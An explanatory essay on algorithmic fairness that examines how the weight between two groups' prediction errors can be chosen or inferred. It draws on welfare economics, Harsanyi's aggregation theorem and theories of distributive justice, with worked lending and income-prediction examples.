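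Liu and colleagues offer two ways to handle missing outcomes. The first assumes that, among people with the same recorded inputs, approval is unrelated to the outcome. The analyst can then use people whose outcomes were observed to represent similar people whose outcomes are missing. If the lender approved a quarter of applicants with a certain kind of file, each of those borrowers counts four times. This recovers the frontier for any choice of loss. It fails if the lender approved nobody with that kind of file, or if loan officers relied on something they did not record, such as an impression from an interview.

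The second makes no assumption about how the lender chose whom to approach. It measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and unfairness by the difference in approval rates between the two groups. The lender knows the approval decision for everyone. Liu and colleagues ask whether any set of missing outcomes would put the existing model on the frontier. If none would, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

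This is possible because some mistakes can be identified without the missing data. If the lender approved every applicant with a certain kind of file and most of them defaulted, refusing such applicants would be more accurate, whether or not the people it turned away would have repaid. The alternative also must not widen the gap in approval rates, which may require other changes.

Because the method assumes so little, its results will often be inconclusive, especially where the lender refused many people. As of October 2026, Liu and colleagues were still developing software and applications to real data, so nobody yet knows how often their method can show that a lender's or a court's model could be improved. A lender could learn more by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

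## What does the weight say about the cost of errors in each group?

A designer who minimises λR_r + (1 − λ)R_b will accept up to λ/(1 − λ) units of extra average error for the blue group to reduce the red group's average error by one unit. At λ = 2/3 the limit is two units, and at λ = 0.9 it is nine. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so weights of 2 and 1 select the same model as weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

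A designer with λ = 2/3 gives the red group's average error twice the weight of the blue group's. This doesn't imply that the designer thinks an error about a red person is twice as bad as one about a blue person, because the groups can differ in size and in how much an error harms each member.

### Per-person weights

Suppose 900 red and 100 blue people apply for a loan, and a group's risk is its share of wrong decisions. One more wrong decision about a red applicant raises the red group's risk, R_r, by 1/900, which adds λ/900 to the objective. One more about a blue applicant adds (1 − λ)/100. At λ = 0.9 both errors add 0.001, so an error counts the same in either group. At λ = 0.5 an error about a blue applicant adds nine times as much as one about a red applicant.

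Dividing a group's weight by its share of the population gives the per-person weight, which averages 1 over the whole population. With red people at 90%, the figures are:

| λ | Weight per red person | Weight per blue person | Blue weight ÷ red weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 2.50 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 0.74 | 3.33 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 5.00 | 9 |

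A designer who chooses λ = 2/3 gives the red group twice the weight of the blue group, but gives each blue person 4.5 times the weight of each red person, so critics could argue that the choice favors either group.

Fallah and colleagues call λ = 0.9 a natural choice in this case but note that a designer may prefer λ = 0.5 so that the larger group does not overshadow the smaller one. Machine-learning researchers often use this equal weighting, and some choose a compromise between the two values. For instance, weights proportional to the square roots of the group sizes would give λ = 0.75.

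Giving everyone the same weight is still a choice. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) point out that maximising plain accuracy already maximises a measure of social welfare, one that weights everyone equally and assumes that everyone benefits equally from a correct prediction. The assumption of equal benefit is often the harder one to believe.

The weight on each person's error also changes when the groups' shares of the population change. If blue people grow from 10% to 20% of applicants while λ stays at 0.5, the weight on a blue person's error falls from nine times that on a red person's to four times. To keep the ratio at nine, the lender would have to lower λ to about 0.31. The relevant shares are those among the people the model will score, which may differ from the shares in the training sample.

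### People, harm and priority

Let N_g be the number of people in group g, and h_g the harm that one unit of loss does to a member. Let m_g be the moral priority of that member, meaning how much the designer counts each unit of harm to them. The total cost of errors is then

N_r h_r m_r R_r + N_b h_b m_b R_b.

Dividing both multipliers by their sum does not change which model is best, and it turns them into λ and 1 − λ. Therefore

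λ/(1 − λ) = (N_r/N_b) × (h_r/h_b) × (m_r/m_b).

Suppose again that 90% of applicants are red, so the ratio of people is 9. An error harms a red applicant a third as much as it harms a blue applicant, perhaps because most red applicants have savings or another lender. The designer also counts a unit of harm to a red applicant two-thirds as much as a unit of harm to a blue applicant, because blue applicants are worse off to begin with. The product is 9 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2, so λ = 2/3.

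Other designers could reach the same λ for quite different reasons:

| Designer | Ratio of people | Ratio of harm | Ratio of priority | λ | λ if the harm turns out to be equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| B | 9 | 2/9 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 2/9 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| D | 9 | 1/9 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Designer B gives nobody priority but believes that errors hurt blue applicants much more than red ones. Designer C believes that errors hurt everyone equally but gives blue applicants a high priority. Designer D gives priority to the red majority, and λ falls to 2/3 only because D believes that errors barely hurt red applicants. A fifth designer may have no view about harm or priority and want only equal risks. This designer would also report λ = 2/3, because the two risks are equal at that weight in the one-coefficient example with equal noise.

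The last column shows that these designers would build the same model today but disagree as soon as they learned something new about harm. Publishing the three ratios is therefore more informative than publishing λ alone. The priority is a moral judgement, but the lender can count the people and study the harm, for example by finding out how long refused applicants go without credit and what they pay for it elsewhere.

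### What a unit of loss measures

The ratio of harm depends on how the designer measures loss. Suppose a lender predicts how many days late a payment will be, and its predictions are off by 10 days for every red borrower and by 1 day for every blue borrower. A new model would be off by 9 days for every red borrower and by 3 days for every blue borrower.

Under squared loss, the red group's risk falls by 19 (from 100 to 81) and the blue group's rises by 8 (from 1 to 9), so a lender with λ = 0.5 adopts the new model. Under absolute loss, which measures error in days, the red group's risk falls by 1 and the blue group's rises by 2. With the same λ, the lender now keeps the old model, so a λ chosen for one loss should not be carried over to another.

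Changing the units for both groups, say from days to hours, makes no difference, but changing them for only one group does. A designer might divide each group's risk by the variance of that group's outcomes, to allow for some outcomes being harder to predict. If the variance is 4 for the red group and 1 for the blue group, equal weights on the rescaled risks are equivalent to λ = 0.2 on the original risks.

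The harm an error does also depends on its kind. Suppose a wrong refusal does an applicant 4 units of harm and a wrong approval does 1. If 80% of the errors about red applicants are refusals, the average error does a red applicant 3.4 units of harm. If only 20% of the errors about blue applicants are refusals, their average is 1.6. The average error then does about 2.1 times as much harm in the red group, even if both groups would suffer equally from the same mistake. This ratio may also change along the frontier, because the mix of errors can change as the model moves.

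One remedy is to measure loss by the harm that errors cause. In Liang and colleagues' model, the loss can represent the harm of a decision as well as its inaccuracy. If a unit of loss is the same amount of harm in both groups, λ depends only on the number of people in each group and their priority. The designer has to estimate the harm of each kind of error, but choosing λ without an estimate still involves an implicit guess about that harm.

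Some people may not benefit from greater accuracy. Raising λ to help Black borrowers with a credit score of 650 raises their predicted risk, which harms them if losing a loan would hurt them more than struggling to repay it.

### Welfare weights in public economics

Economists face a similar problem when a tax reform makes some people richer and others poorer. In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (2013; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2016), Saez and Stantcheva define a person's welfare weight as the value society puts on giving that person one more dollar to spend. To judge a small reform, they multiply each person's gain or loss in dollars by the person's weight and sum the results. Under the best tax system, no small budget-neutral reform has a positive total. The same condition holds for a model that minimises weighted risk, with units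 of loss in place of dollars.

Their weights combine harm and priority in the same way. They show that a tax system that is optimal under their weights also satisfies the conditions for maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities. In that sum, a person's weight, or priority, is their welfare weight divided by the utility they get from one more dollar. So the value of giving someone a dollar is the good it does them multiplied by their priority. If a dollar does a poor person three times as much good as a rich person, and the poor have 1.5 times the priority, a poor person's dollar counts 4.5 times as much, which is also the ratio between a blue and a red applicant for designer A.

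The priority doesn't have to be based on anyone's utility. Saez and Stantcheva let it depend on facts that may not affect how much a person enjoys a dollar, such as a disadvantaged family background. They also let it leave out facts that do affect utility, such as a taste for leisure, if society sees no reason to compensate people for them.

Welfare weights can also depend on the situation. Suppose a designer thinks that extra error is worse for a group that already has more of it, and so minimises R_r² + R_b². A small change in a group's risk then counts in proportion to that risk. In the one-coefficient example with equal noise, this designer's best model is at λ ≈ 0.56. Raising the blue group's noise variance from 1 to 3 moves the best model to λ ≈ 0.37. The designer has the same values in both cases, but could not have named either λ before solving the problem. Saez and Stantcheva make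 the same point about taxes.

This flexibility has two drawbacks. *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (Sher, 2021) argues that using the weights to compare policies can produce contradictory results. Saez and Stantcheva also acknowledge that their method evaluates only small changes and cannot rank two tax systems that both pass the test. A designer who starts from a single objective, whether a weighted sum or a sum of squares, avoids both drawbacks because the objective gives each model one score.

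A tax on income cannot depend on everything that affects a person's welfare weight, so Saez and Stantcheva average the weights of all the people at each income. This loses no relevant information, because people with the same income face the same change in tax. Averaging weights over a group is riskier for a predictor, because changing the predictor can change the errors of the group's members by different amounts.

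Suppose half of the red group is rich, with a welfare weight of 1, and half is poor, with a weight of 3. A new model lowers the average loss of the rich half by 0.06 and raises that of the poor half by 0.02. The group's risk falls by 0.02, which counts as an improvement at any λ above zero, even though the welfare-weighted gain to the rich half (0.06 × 1) and loss to the poor half (0.02 × 3) cancel out. Most research on algorithmic bias compares group averages, so it misses such differences within a group. Liang and colleagues name one notable exception, individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and others proposed in 2012 and which requires a model to treat similar people similarly.

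### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The best-known argument for adding up the groups' risks, rather than adding their squares or combining them in some other way, comes from the economist John Harsanyi. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) starts from people's preferences between lotteries. If a person's preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms, we can give each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

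The theorem has three conditions:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms.
- Society's preferences between lotteries satisfy them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. If at least one person prefers the first lottery and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant, and that the weights can all be positive.

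The proof starts from the third condition, which makes the social value of a lottery depend only on each person's expected utility. If a fair coin decides between two outcomes, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for those outcomes. By the second condition, the social value of the coin toss is also halfway between the social values of the two outcomes. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture of outcomes, so social value must change at a constant rate as each person's utility changes, as it does in a weighted sum but not in a sum of squares.

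The argument also works with two groups in place of individuals, if each group prefers whichever lottery over models gives it the lower expected risk. A designer who meets the three conditions must then rank models by λR_r + (1 − λ)R_b for some λ.

Not everyone will accept the conditions. Suppose a designer can choose a model that gives both groups a risk of 3, or toss a coin once between two models, one with group risks of 1 and 5 and the other with 5 and 1. Each group's expected risk is 3 either way, so the third condition requires the designer to be indifferent. But the toss always leaves one group with a risk of 5. A designer who dislikes large gaps between the groups has a reason to prefer the first model, and so does one who minimises the expected sum of squared risks, which is 18 for the first model and 26 for the toss.

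Economists have criticised both conditions on society's preferences. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, cite Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to applying the axioms to society and Fleurbaey's later objection to the third condition when outcomes are risky. Mongin and Pivato (2016) add that the theorem does not extend from risk, where the probabilities are given, to uncertainty, where they are not.

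### Does the sum measure well-being?

Harsanyi took the theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem established "only linearity". Its utilities describe how people choose between lotteries, and the theorem doesn't show that these utilities also measure well-being.

Suppose two people each have a utility equal to the square root of their well-being. Each would be indifferent between a certain well-being of 4 and an even chance of 0 or 16. With equal weights, the theorem's sum of utilities is 4 whether one person has a well-being of 16 and the other 0, or both have a well-being of 4. The sum ranks these outcomes as equally good, although total well-being is 16 in the first and 8 in the second. So a sum of utilities may favour the worse off.

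In a related argument from 1991, John Weymark held that the weighted sum reflects a convenient choice of numbers and has no moral significance. Applying an increasing function to all of a person's utilities keeps their order, so the new numbers represent that person's preferences just as well. But the social ranking might no longer be a plain weighted sum of the new numbers.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves replies that the objection assumes a scale of well-being that may never have existed. Before economists studied lotteries, people could say that one life was better than another, but perhaps nothing determined whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to propose a scale, and the dispute is about the meaning of a word. This reply will not persuade anyone who thinks, as Sen did, that we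 can judge the sizes of gains by introspection.

To answer the objection, Fleurbaey and Mongin start with a classical utilitarian who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total well-being. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. No such extension exists in the square-root example. The utilitarian prefers 16 for the first person and 0 for the second to 4 for each. With weights a and b on the two people's utilities, this requires 4a > 2a + 2b, so a must be larger than b. But the utilitarian also prefers 0 for the first person and 16 for the second to 4 for each, which requires b to be larger than a.

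They prove that, under fairly general assumptions, the extension is possible only if each person's utilities measure well-being, up to a choice of zero point and unit. Anyone else who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being. This seems a good answer to Sen, but only for people who accept the conditions.

In a separate exchange, John Broome and Mathias Risse used measurement theory to defend Harsanyi. Weymark (2005) granted in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* that they had identified a feature of expected utility that he and Sen had ignored, but did not accept their defence.

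None of these replies shows that the weights should be equal. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's conditions lead at most to weighted utilitarianism, and that equal weights need a further assumption. The weights also depend on the units of utility, because doubling one person's utilities and halving that person's weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged. For the same reason, no set of choices between models can show that designer A's ratio of 4.5 is the product of 3 for harm and 1.5 for priority. Separating these factors requires a way to compare one person's well-being with another's.

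### Reading a weight off an existing model

One can start from a model and ask which weights would make it the best, rather than choosing weights and finding the best model. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, do this for classifiers that hand out something desirable, such as loans. They show that any classifier trained to minimise a loss makes the same decisions as a planner who maximises a weighted sum of individuals' utilities, for some set of weights. A person's implied weight is inversely proportional to how much that person gains from a little more of the good.

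An earlier paper, Hu and Chen (2018), *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, applies the idea to lending. Suppose a lender's classifier gives a rich and a poor applicant the same score, and a loan would do the poor applicant four times as much good. A planner who is indifferent between them must give the rich applicant four times the weight. The lender may never have thought about who gains most from a loan, yet its decisions are those of a planner who favours the rich. (With yes-or-no decisions the implied weights are not unique, since any weights that put the accepted applicants ahead of the refused ones will do.)

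The implied weight is simpler to find with two groups. If the set of achievable risks is convex, the slope of the frontier at a Pareto-optimal model gives its λ. A model at a corner has a range of implied weights, and dominated or levelled-down models have none strictly between 0 and 1. In the one-coefficient example, the model with β = 1.5 has an implied λ of 0.8. A designer who simply chose the midpoint between the groups' best coefficients, 1 and 2, would appear to care four times as much about the red group's risk as about the blue group's. But if 90% of people are red, the per-person weights are 0.89 for red people and 2 for blue people, so the same designer appears to favour the blue minority.

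Economists have applied the same method to tax systems and call it the inverse-optimum approach. *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) applied it to all US income tax returns from 2012. Giving one more dollar to people with low earnings cost the government about $1.15, because some of them changed how much they earned to get more tax credits. Giving one more dollar to people with high incomes by cutting their tax rates cost about $0.65, because they earned more and paid tax on it. A planner would therefore have no reason to change the tax schedule if they valued a dollar to the poor about 1.77 times as much as a dollar to the rich.

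Hendren's weights are costs that exist whatever anyone thinks about fairness, so they don't imply that Congress holds this view. The government could take a dollar from the poor and use the savings to give the rich about $1.77. Hendren uses the weights because they measure economic efficiency without requiring a moral position.

The slope of the frontier is a cost in the same sense. At β = 1.5, lowering the red group's risk by a small amount raises the blue group's by four times as much, whatever the designer wants. The slope matches the designer's valuation only if the designer knew the alternatives, was free to choose among them, cared only about the two risks, and ended up with the intended model. Many lenders have never drawn a frontier, but ordinary training still gives them an implied λ. Fallah and colleagues point out that a model trained on limited data can also implement welfare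 weights its designer never intended.

An implied weight is therefore weak evidence of intent by itself, but it limits how someone can defend a model. Anyone who claims that β = 1.5 gives the lowest total cost of errors, with each group's cost proportional to its risk, has to defend a cost per unit of risk that is four times as high for the red group as for the blue group. The evidence of intent is stronger if the lender saw the whole curve before choosing, because by keeping β = 1.5 it knowingly declined to lower the blue group's risk by nearly four units for each unit added to the red group's.

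Even then, the lender could have any of several kinds of reasons, as designers A to D show. We could learn more from repeated choices. If a lender's models have an implied λ near 0.8 in several markets with differently shaped frontiers, the lender is probably aiming for a weight of about that size. If the implied weights vary widely, it may be following some other rule, such as choosing a midpoint each time.

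## Which weight do theories of distributive justice recommend?

A utilitarian can choose λ before seeing any models, because it depends only on how many people each group has and how much errors hurt them. Under most other theories, the choice depends on the group risks that each model produces, so finding λ requires a search along the frontier, and the result can change when the frontier does.

The earlier example with a noisier blue group shows how far apart the answers can be. The lender chooses one coefficient β, and the group risks are

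R_r = (β − 1)² + 1

R_b = 4(β − 2)² + 3.

Suppose the two groups are equally large. The blue group has the higher risk at every β, and its risk is never below 3. Even in this case, seriously proposed rules give values of λ ranging from 0 to 1.

### Counting people or counting groups

Utilitarians want to minimize the total harm from errors. If a unit of loss harms everyone equally, each group's weight is its share of the population. In the example, λ is 0.5, β is 1.80, and the risks are 1.64 for the red group and 3.16 for the blue group.

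John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem supports using a weighted sum of the risks, and he also had an argument for how to choose the weights. In this setting, his impartial observer must choose a model for a society without knowing who they will be in it, so they cannot favour their own group. They have the same chance of being each person. If 90% of people are red, the observer has a 90% chance of facing the red group's average error and a 10% chance of facing the blue group's. The expected error is 0.9R_r + 0.1R_b, so λ is 0.9.

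This can greatly increase a small minority's risk. Moving from λ = 0.5 to λ = 0.9 raises the blue group's risk from 3.16 to 4.92 but lowers the red group's only from 1.64 to 1.09. In *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, Rigobon (2023) repeats the standard objection that a utilitarian would accept a large increase in inequality for a tiny gain in the average, but also asks why a rule that weighs everyone's needs equally should count as the unfair one.

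The observer's choice also depends on their attitude to risk. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, let the observer maximise

p_r φ(U_r) + p_b φ(U_b),

where p_g is a group's share of the population, U_g is its average utility and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the observer is a utilitarian. If φ flattens out as utility rises, the observer will give up some average utility to reduce the risk of landing in the worse-off group. With φ as the square root and two equally large groups, utilities of 2 and 2 beat utilities of 1 and 3. In the limit of extreme caution, only the worse-off group counts.

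So ignorance of one's own identity does not determine the weight. A follower of Harsanyi can reply that the utilities already reflect people's attitudes to risk, and that applying φ counts their caution twice. The version with groups also assumes that the observer fears belonging to the worse-off group more than being an unlucky member of the better-off one, and it is not obvious why the observer should.

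An observer with an even chance of belonging to each group would weight the groups equally whatever their sizes. But the result of equal weighting depends on how the designer draws the groups. If an analyst splits the red group into two halves with identical risks and weights all three groups equally, red people's total weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and their risk falls from 1.64 to 1.44, although nothing about any borrower has changed. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, points out that weights based on population size avoid this, since the weights of the two halves add up to the weight of the whole. Anyone who prefers equal group weights therefore needs a reason for choosing these groups over finer ones.

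### Priority to the worse-off group

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They place no value on equality itself.

Cousins derives a family of objectives that fits this view. The measure of overall harm must rise when any group's risk rises, must not depend on the groups' names, and must compare two models without regard to groups that have the same risk under both. It must also be in the same units as the risks. With some technical conditions, this leaves only the power means

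(w_r R_r^p + w_b R_b^p)^(1/p),

where w_r and w_b are weights such as population shares. One more axiom says that moving risk from a worse-off group to a better-off one, with the average unchanged, must not increase overall harm as long as the risks end up closer together. This requires p to be at least 1. At p = 1 the rule is utilitarian, and the larger p is, the more the worse-off group dominates.

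For p above 1, λ depends on the risks reached, as it did earlier for the sum of squared risks. Setting the derivative of the power mean to zero gives

λ/(1 − λ) = (w_r/w_b) × (R_r/R_b)^(p − 1),

with both risks measured at the chosen model. In the example, the results are:

| p | λ | Red group's risk | Blue group's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.64 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.76 | 3.06 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 1.92 | 3.01 |
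| no limit | 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Setting p = 2 amounts to minimising the sum of squared risks. The blue group's risk is then about 1.7 times the red group's, so its weight is also about 1.7 times the red group's.

The axioms don't determine whether p should be 2 or 5. Without the requirement about units, they also don't require the family to use powers of the risks. Rigobon instead uses exponentials of the losses, so the weights depend on the difference between two losses rather than their ratio. With Rigobon's parameter set to 1, this formula gives λ ≈ 0.24 for the two group risks.

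The choice of model can also depend on whether the designer counts mistakes or successes, even if both measures give priority to the worse-off group. Suppose model A is wrong for 2% of red people and 40% of blue people, and model B is wrong for 25% and 30%. B is better if the designer minimises the sum of the squared error rates (0.153 against 0.160). A is better if the designer maximises the sum of the square roots of the shares of correct decisions (1.76 against 1.70). Cousins shows that the two approaches generally disagree except at the extremes of the family, and recommends working with risk, since a loss with no upper limit has no natural conversion into a benefit. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) instead applies similar axioms to the benefits people receive from decisions.

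### The minimax rule

The minimax rule makes the worse-off group's risk as small as possible. Here it gives β = 2, with risks of 2 and 3, at λ = 0. Computer scientists often call a designer who follows it Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls argued that people who did not know their place in society, their talents or even their idea of a good life would accept the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

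This rule determines λ, so the designer does not choose it. If a Pareto-optimal model gives both groups the same risk, Martinez and colleagues prove that it is the minimax model, and λ is the weight that produces it. If one group has the higher risk along the whole frontier, that group gets all the weight. In the example, the minimax λ is 2/3 when both groups have a noise variance of 1. Raising the blue group's noise variance to 1.5 lowers λ to 0.49, and raising it to 2 or more lowers λ to 0, even though the designer's values do not change.

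Martinez and colleagues find the weight with APStar, the search algorithm described earlier. After each round of training, APStar shifts weight towards the groups whose risk is at or above a target, which is the lowest worst-group risk so far. It does this by mixing the current weights with a second set, which divides the weight equally among those groups and gives the rest zero. The second set's share of the mix shrinks as the rounds go on.

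The algorithm relies on the fact that once a group's risk is below the target, moving weight towards that group keeps it there. In the equal-noise example, the algorithm starts from equal weights and mixes half and half in the first round. This moves λ from 0.50 to 0.75, past its limit of 2/3, and later rounds move it to 0.50, 0.63, 0.70, 0.58 and 0.64. In the noisier-blue example, the algorithm always shifts weight towards the blue group, so λ falls towards 0.

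Critics object that the rule ignores everyone outside the worst-off group. Moving from the prioritarian model with p = 2 to the minimax model lowers the blue group's risk by 0.06 and raises the red group's by 0.24. The increase in the red group's risk per unit of reduction in the blue group's grows along the way, without limit as the model approaches minimax. A defender has to say that the reduction justifies the increase however large this ratio becomes.

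### Would Rawls apply the rule to prediction errors?

Rawls wrote his principles for the "basic structure of society", the major institutions that distribute rights, duties and advantages. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) argues that these principles therefore give little guidance on local decisions, such as those of a single lender or court. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) adds that the difference principle applies only after society has secured equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and that it applies to a broad index of what Rawls called primary goods, which is unlike a single number from a model. The paper concludes that computer scientists have misapplied the theory, but does not decide whether the theory itself is flawed.

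Others think Rawls's ideas also apply beyond the institutions he had in mind. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) takes this view, but adds that anyone who uses the ideas must defend that choice for their setting. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) stresses that the difference principle concerns how well off the worst-off are in absolute terms. Most fairness measures concern gaps between groups, so on this reading they are further from Rawls than the minimax rule is.

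Rigobon observes that the minimax rule for groups is Rawlsian between groups but utilitarian within them, because it averages over each group's members. Rigobon thinks that minimising the largest loss of any individual comes closer to Rawls. But then one very unusual borrower can determine the whole model, and if outcomes are noisy, that borrower may just have been unlucky.

The most serious difficulty is that the group with the highest prediction error need not be the least advantaged group. At a credit score of 650, equal weights left White borrowers with the higher risk, so the minimax rule would make the model more accurate for them and less accurate for Black borrowers. Rawls's name is therefore little reason to favour the rule. The rule needs its own defence, and it has a reasonable one where people are badly off mainly because of the errors themselves, as when a test misses a treatable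 disease.

### Regret and bargaining

Part of the blue group's risk in the example is noise that no model can remove. A designer may think that a group has a complaint only about the part that comes from sharing a model. This part, the group's regret, is its risk minus the lowest risk that any available model gives it. The regrets are (β − 1)² and 4(β − 2)², and the larger of them is smallest at β = 5/3, where both are 0.44. The risks are then 1.44 and 3.44, and λ is 2/3. (Chebyshev scalarisation with equal weights selects the same model.)

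Minimizing the largest regret can hurt a group that has much less to gain than the other. In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) predicted the incomes of workers in North Dakota from their age. Compared with predicting the average income for everyone, using age could improve predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. The minimax-regret model achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, whose incomes it predicted less accurately than the average did. The two regrets were equal because white workers fell short by 174% of their possible improvement, which is about the same amount as 18% of the improvement possible for non-white workers.

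Han and colleagues instead treat the groups as parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, everyone gets a baseline model, such as the plain average. A group's relative improvement is

(baseline risk − actual risk) / (baseline risk − lowest possible risk),

and the designer makes the smaller of the two groups' relative improvements as large as possible. In North Dakota this gave both groups 57%. In the one-coefficient example, suppose that the baseline predicts zero for everyone, which gives risks of 2 and 19. The red group can then improve by at most 1 and the blue group by at most 16. At β = 4/3 each achieves 89% of its possible improvement, with risks of 1.11 and 4.78, and λ is 0.89.

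This is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which two economists proposed for bargaining problems in 1975. For two groups and a convex set of outcomes, it is the only rule that has all four of these properties:

- No other outcome is better for one group without being worse for the other.
- Swapping the groups' labels swaps their results and changes nothing else.
- Multiplying one group's losses by a constant does not affect the choice.
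- A larger set of models never harms a group, provided the baseline and the other group's lowest possible risk stay the same.

The rule also never leaves a group worse off than under the baseline, if the baseline is one of the available models. Nash bargaining, a better-known rule, maximises the product of the two groups' gains over the baseline but lacks the fourth property.

The third property means that if errors harm blue people three times as much as red people, tripling the blue group's losses to reflect this doesn't change the choice. That is reasonable if nobody can compare harms between the groups, but it is a drawback if somebody can, because the rule doesn't use the comparison. The rule also doesn't account for the number of people in each group.

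Whoever picks the baseline also has a good deal of influence over the weight. If the lender already has a bad model with β = 3 and uses it as the baseline, each group can improve by 4, and the rule gives λ = 2/3 instead of 0.89. Han and colleagues suggest deciding which properties matter in a given case and using the rule that has them, and they do not claim that their own rule is always best.

### Why the rules disagree

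The table gives each rule's choice for two equally large groups. The rules in the first three rows use the baseline that predicts zero. The first rule maximises the smaller of the two groups' absolute gains over that baseline.

| Rule | λ | Red group's risk | Blue group's risk | Risk gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest minimum gain over baseline | 1 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| Nash bargaining | 0.93 | 1.05 | 5.44 | 4.39 |
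| Maximin relative improvement | 0.89 | 1.11 | 4.78 | 3.67 |
| Minimax regret | 0.67 | 1.44 | 3.44 | 2.00 |
| Utilitarian, or equal group weights | 0.50 | 1.64 | 3.16 | 1.52 |
| Prioritarian (squared risks) | 0.37 | 1.76 | 3.06 | 1.30 |
| Minimax | 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Smallest gap | none | 2.78 | 3.44 | 0.67 |

The rules at λ = 1 and λ = 0 are both meant to help the group that is doing worst, but they differ on which group that is. The blue group has the higher risk, but the red group can gain at most 1 over the baseline, while the blue group gains at least 12 anywhere on the Pareto frontier.

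Much of the disagreement is about whether a group has a claim on the designer because its outcomes are hard to predict. If the blue group's noise variance falls from 3 to 1, λ stays the same in the first five rows but rises to 0.56 for the prioritarian and to 2/3 for minimax. It seems odd to make red people's predictions worse because of noise that is pure chance. But the blue group's claim looks much stronger if the noise comes from years of careless record-keeping about blue people, and a rule based on regret doesn't account for that claim.

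These differences matter in practice if real groups often have unequal amounts to gain. Han and colleagues checked 400 combinations of US state, input and pair of groups in census data on incomes. The two groups' possible improvements were within about a quarter of each other in only 27% of the combinations, and differed by more than a factor of two in 26%. However, each prediction used a single input, and the gaps between groups might be smaller for models with more inputs.

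### Levelling down

Egalitarians value equality for its own sake. An egalitarian who cares only about the gap between the groups' risks would choose β = 7/3. No λ yields this choice, because both groups' risks are rising there.

The blue group's risk is 3.44 under both the smallest-gap model and the minimax-regret model, but the red group's is 2.78 under the smallest-gap model and 1.44 under the minimax-regret model. The smallest-gap model therefore cuts the gap from 2.00 to 0.67 entirely by making predictions worse for red people. According to the levelling-down objection, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, such a change is not an improvement in any respect, because it is better for nobody. Compared with the minimax model, the smallest-gap model is worse for both groups, including the blue group, which equality was supposed to help.

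Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that researchers often level down without having decided to. Standard fairness measures record only differences between groups, so methods can optimise them by making the better-off group worse off. The paper calls this "strict egalitarianism by default". In medicine, levelling down can mean more missed cancers in one group and no fewer in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues also think levelling down shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected and wastes a chance to help disadvantaged groups. They accept that it could sometimes be justified, but say that researchers rarely collect the evidence needed to show this.

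Their alternative is to require a minimum standard for every group. This is close to sufficientarianism, the view that what matters is whether everyone has enough. In the example, a utilitarian who had to keep both risks at or below 3.1 would choose β = 1.84, which corresponds to λ = 0.43. With a limit of 3.2, the utilitarian's unconstrained choice already complies, so λ stays at 0.5. A limit below 3 is impossible to meet. λ is again derived from something else, here a threshold that has to be justified.

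Most egalitarians care about other things besides equality, so one reply open to them is that a smaller gap counts in favour of a model but doesn't settle the matter. If they add a penalty on the gap to the weighted sum, raising the red group's risk from 1.44 to 2.78 counts as an improvement only if the penalty exceeds the weight on that risk. Some people do seem to have preferences like this. Liang and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment on dividing payoffs in which 31% of subjects were willing to choose a more equal division that left some people worse off and nobody better off.

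Another reply is that accuracy can be a competitive advantage. If a lender has a fixed number of loans and can pick out reliable red applicants more easily than reliable blue ones, worse predictions for the red group may lead to more loans for the blue group. The blue group's risk hasn't changed, but its members are better off, so this is not levelling down. This reply works for loans and jobs but hardly for diagnosis, where a correct result for one patient doesn't leave another worse off.

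Finally, a ban on large gaps would give a hospital or a lender a reason to collect better data on the group it serves badly. This is a good argument for threatening to make the institution level down, but the argument for actually making it do so is much weaker once the better data exist, or if nobody can collect them.

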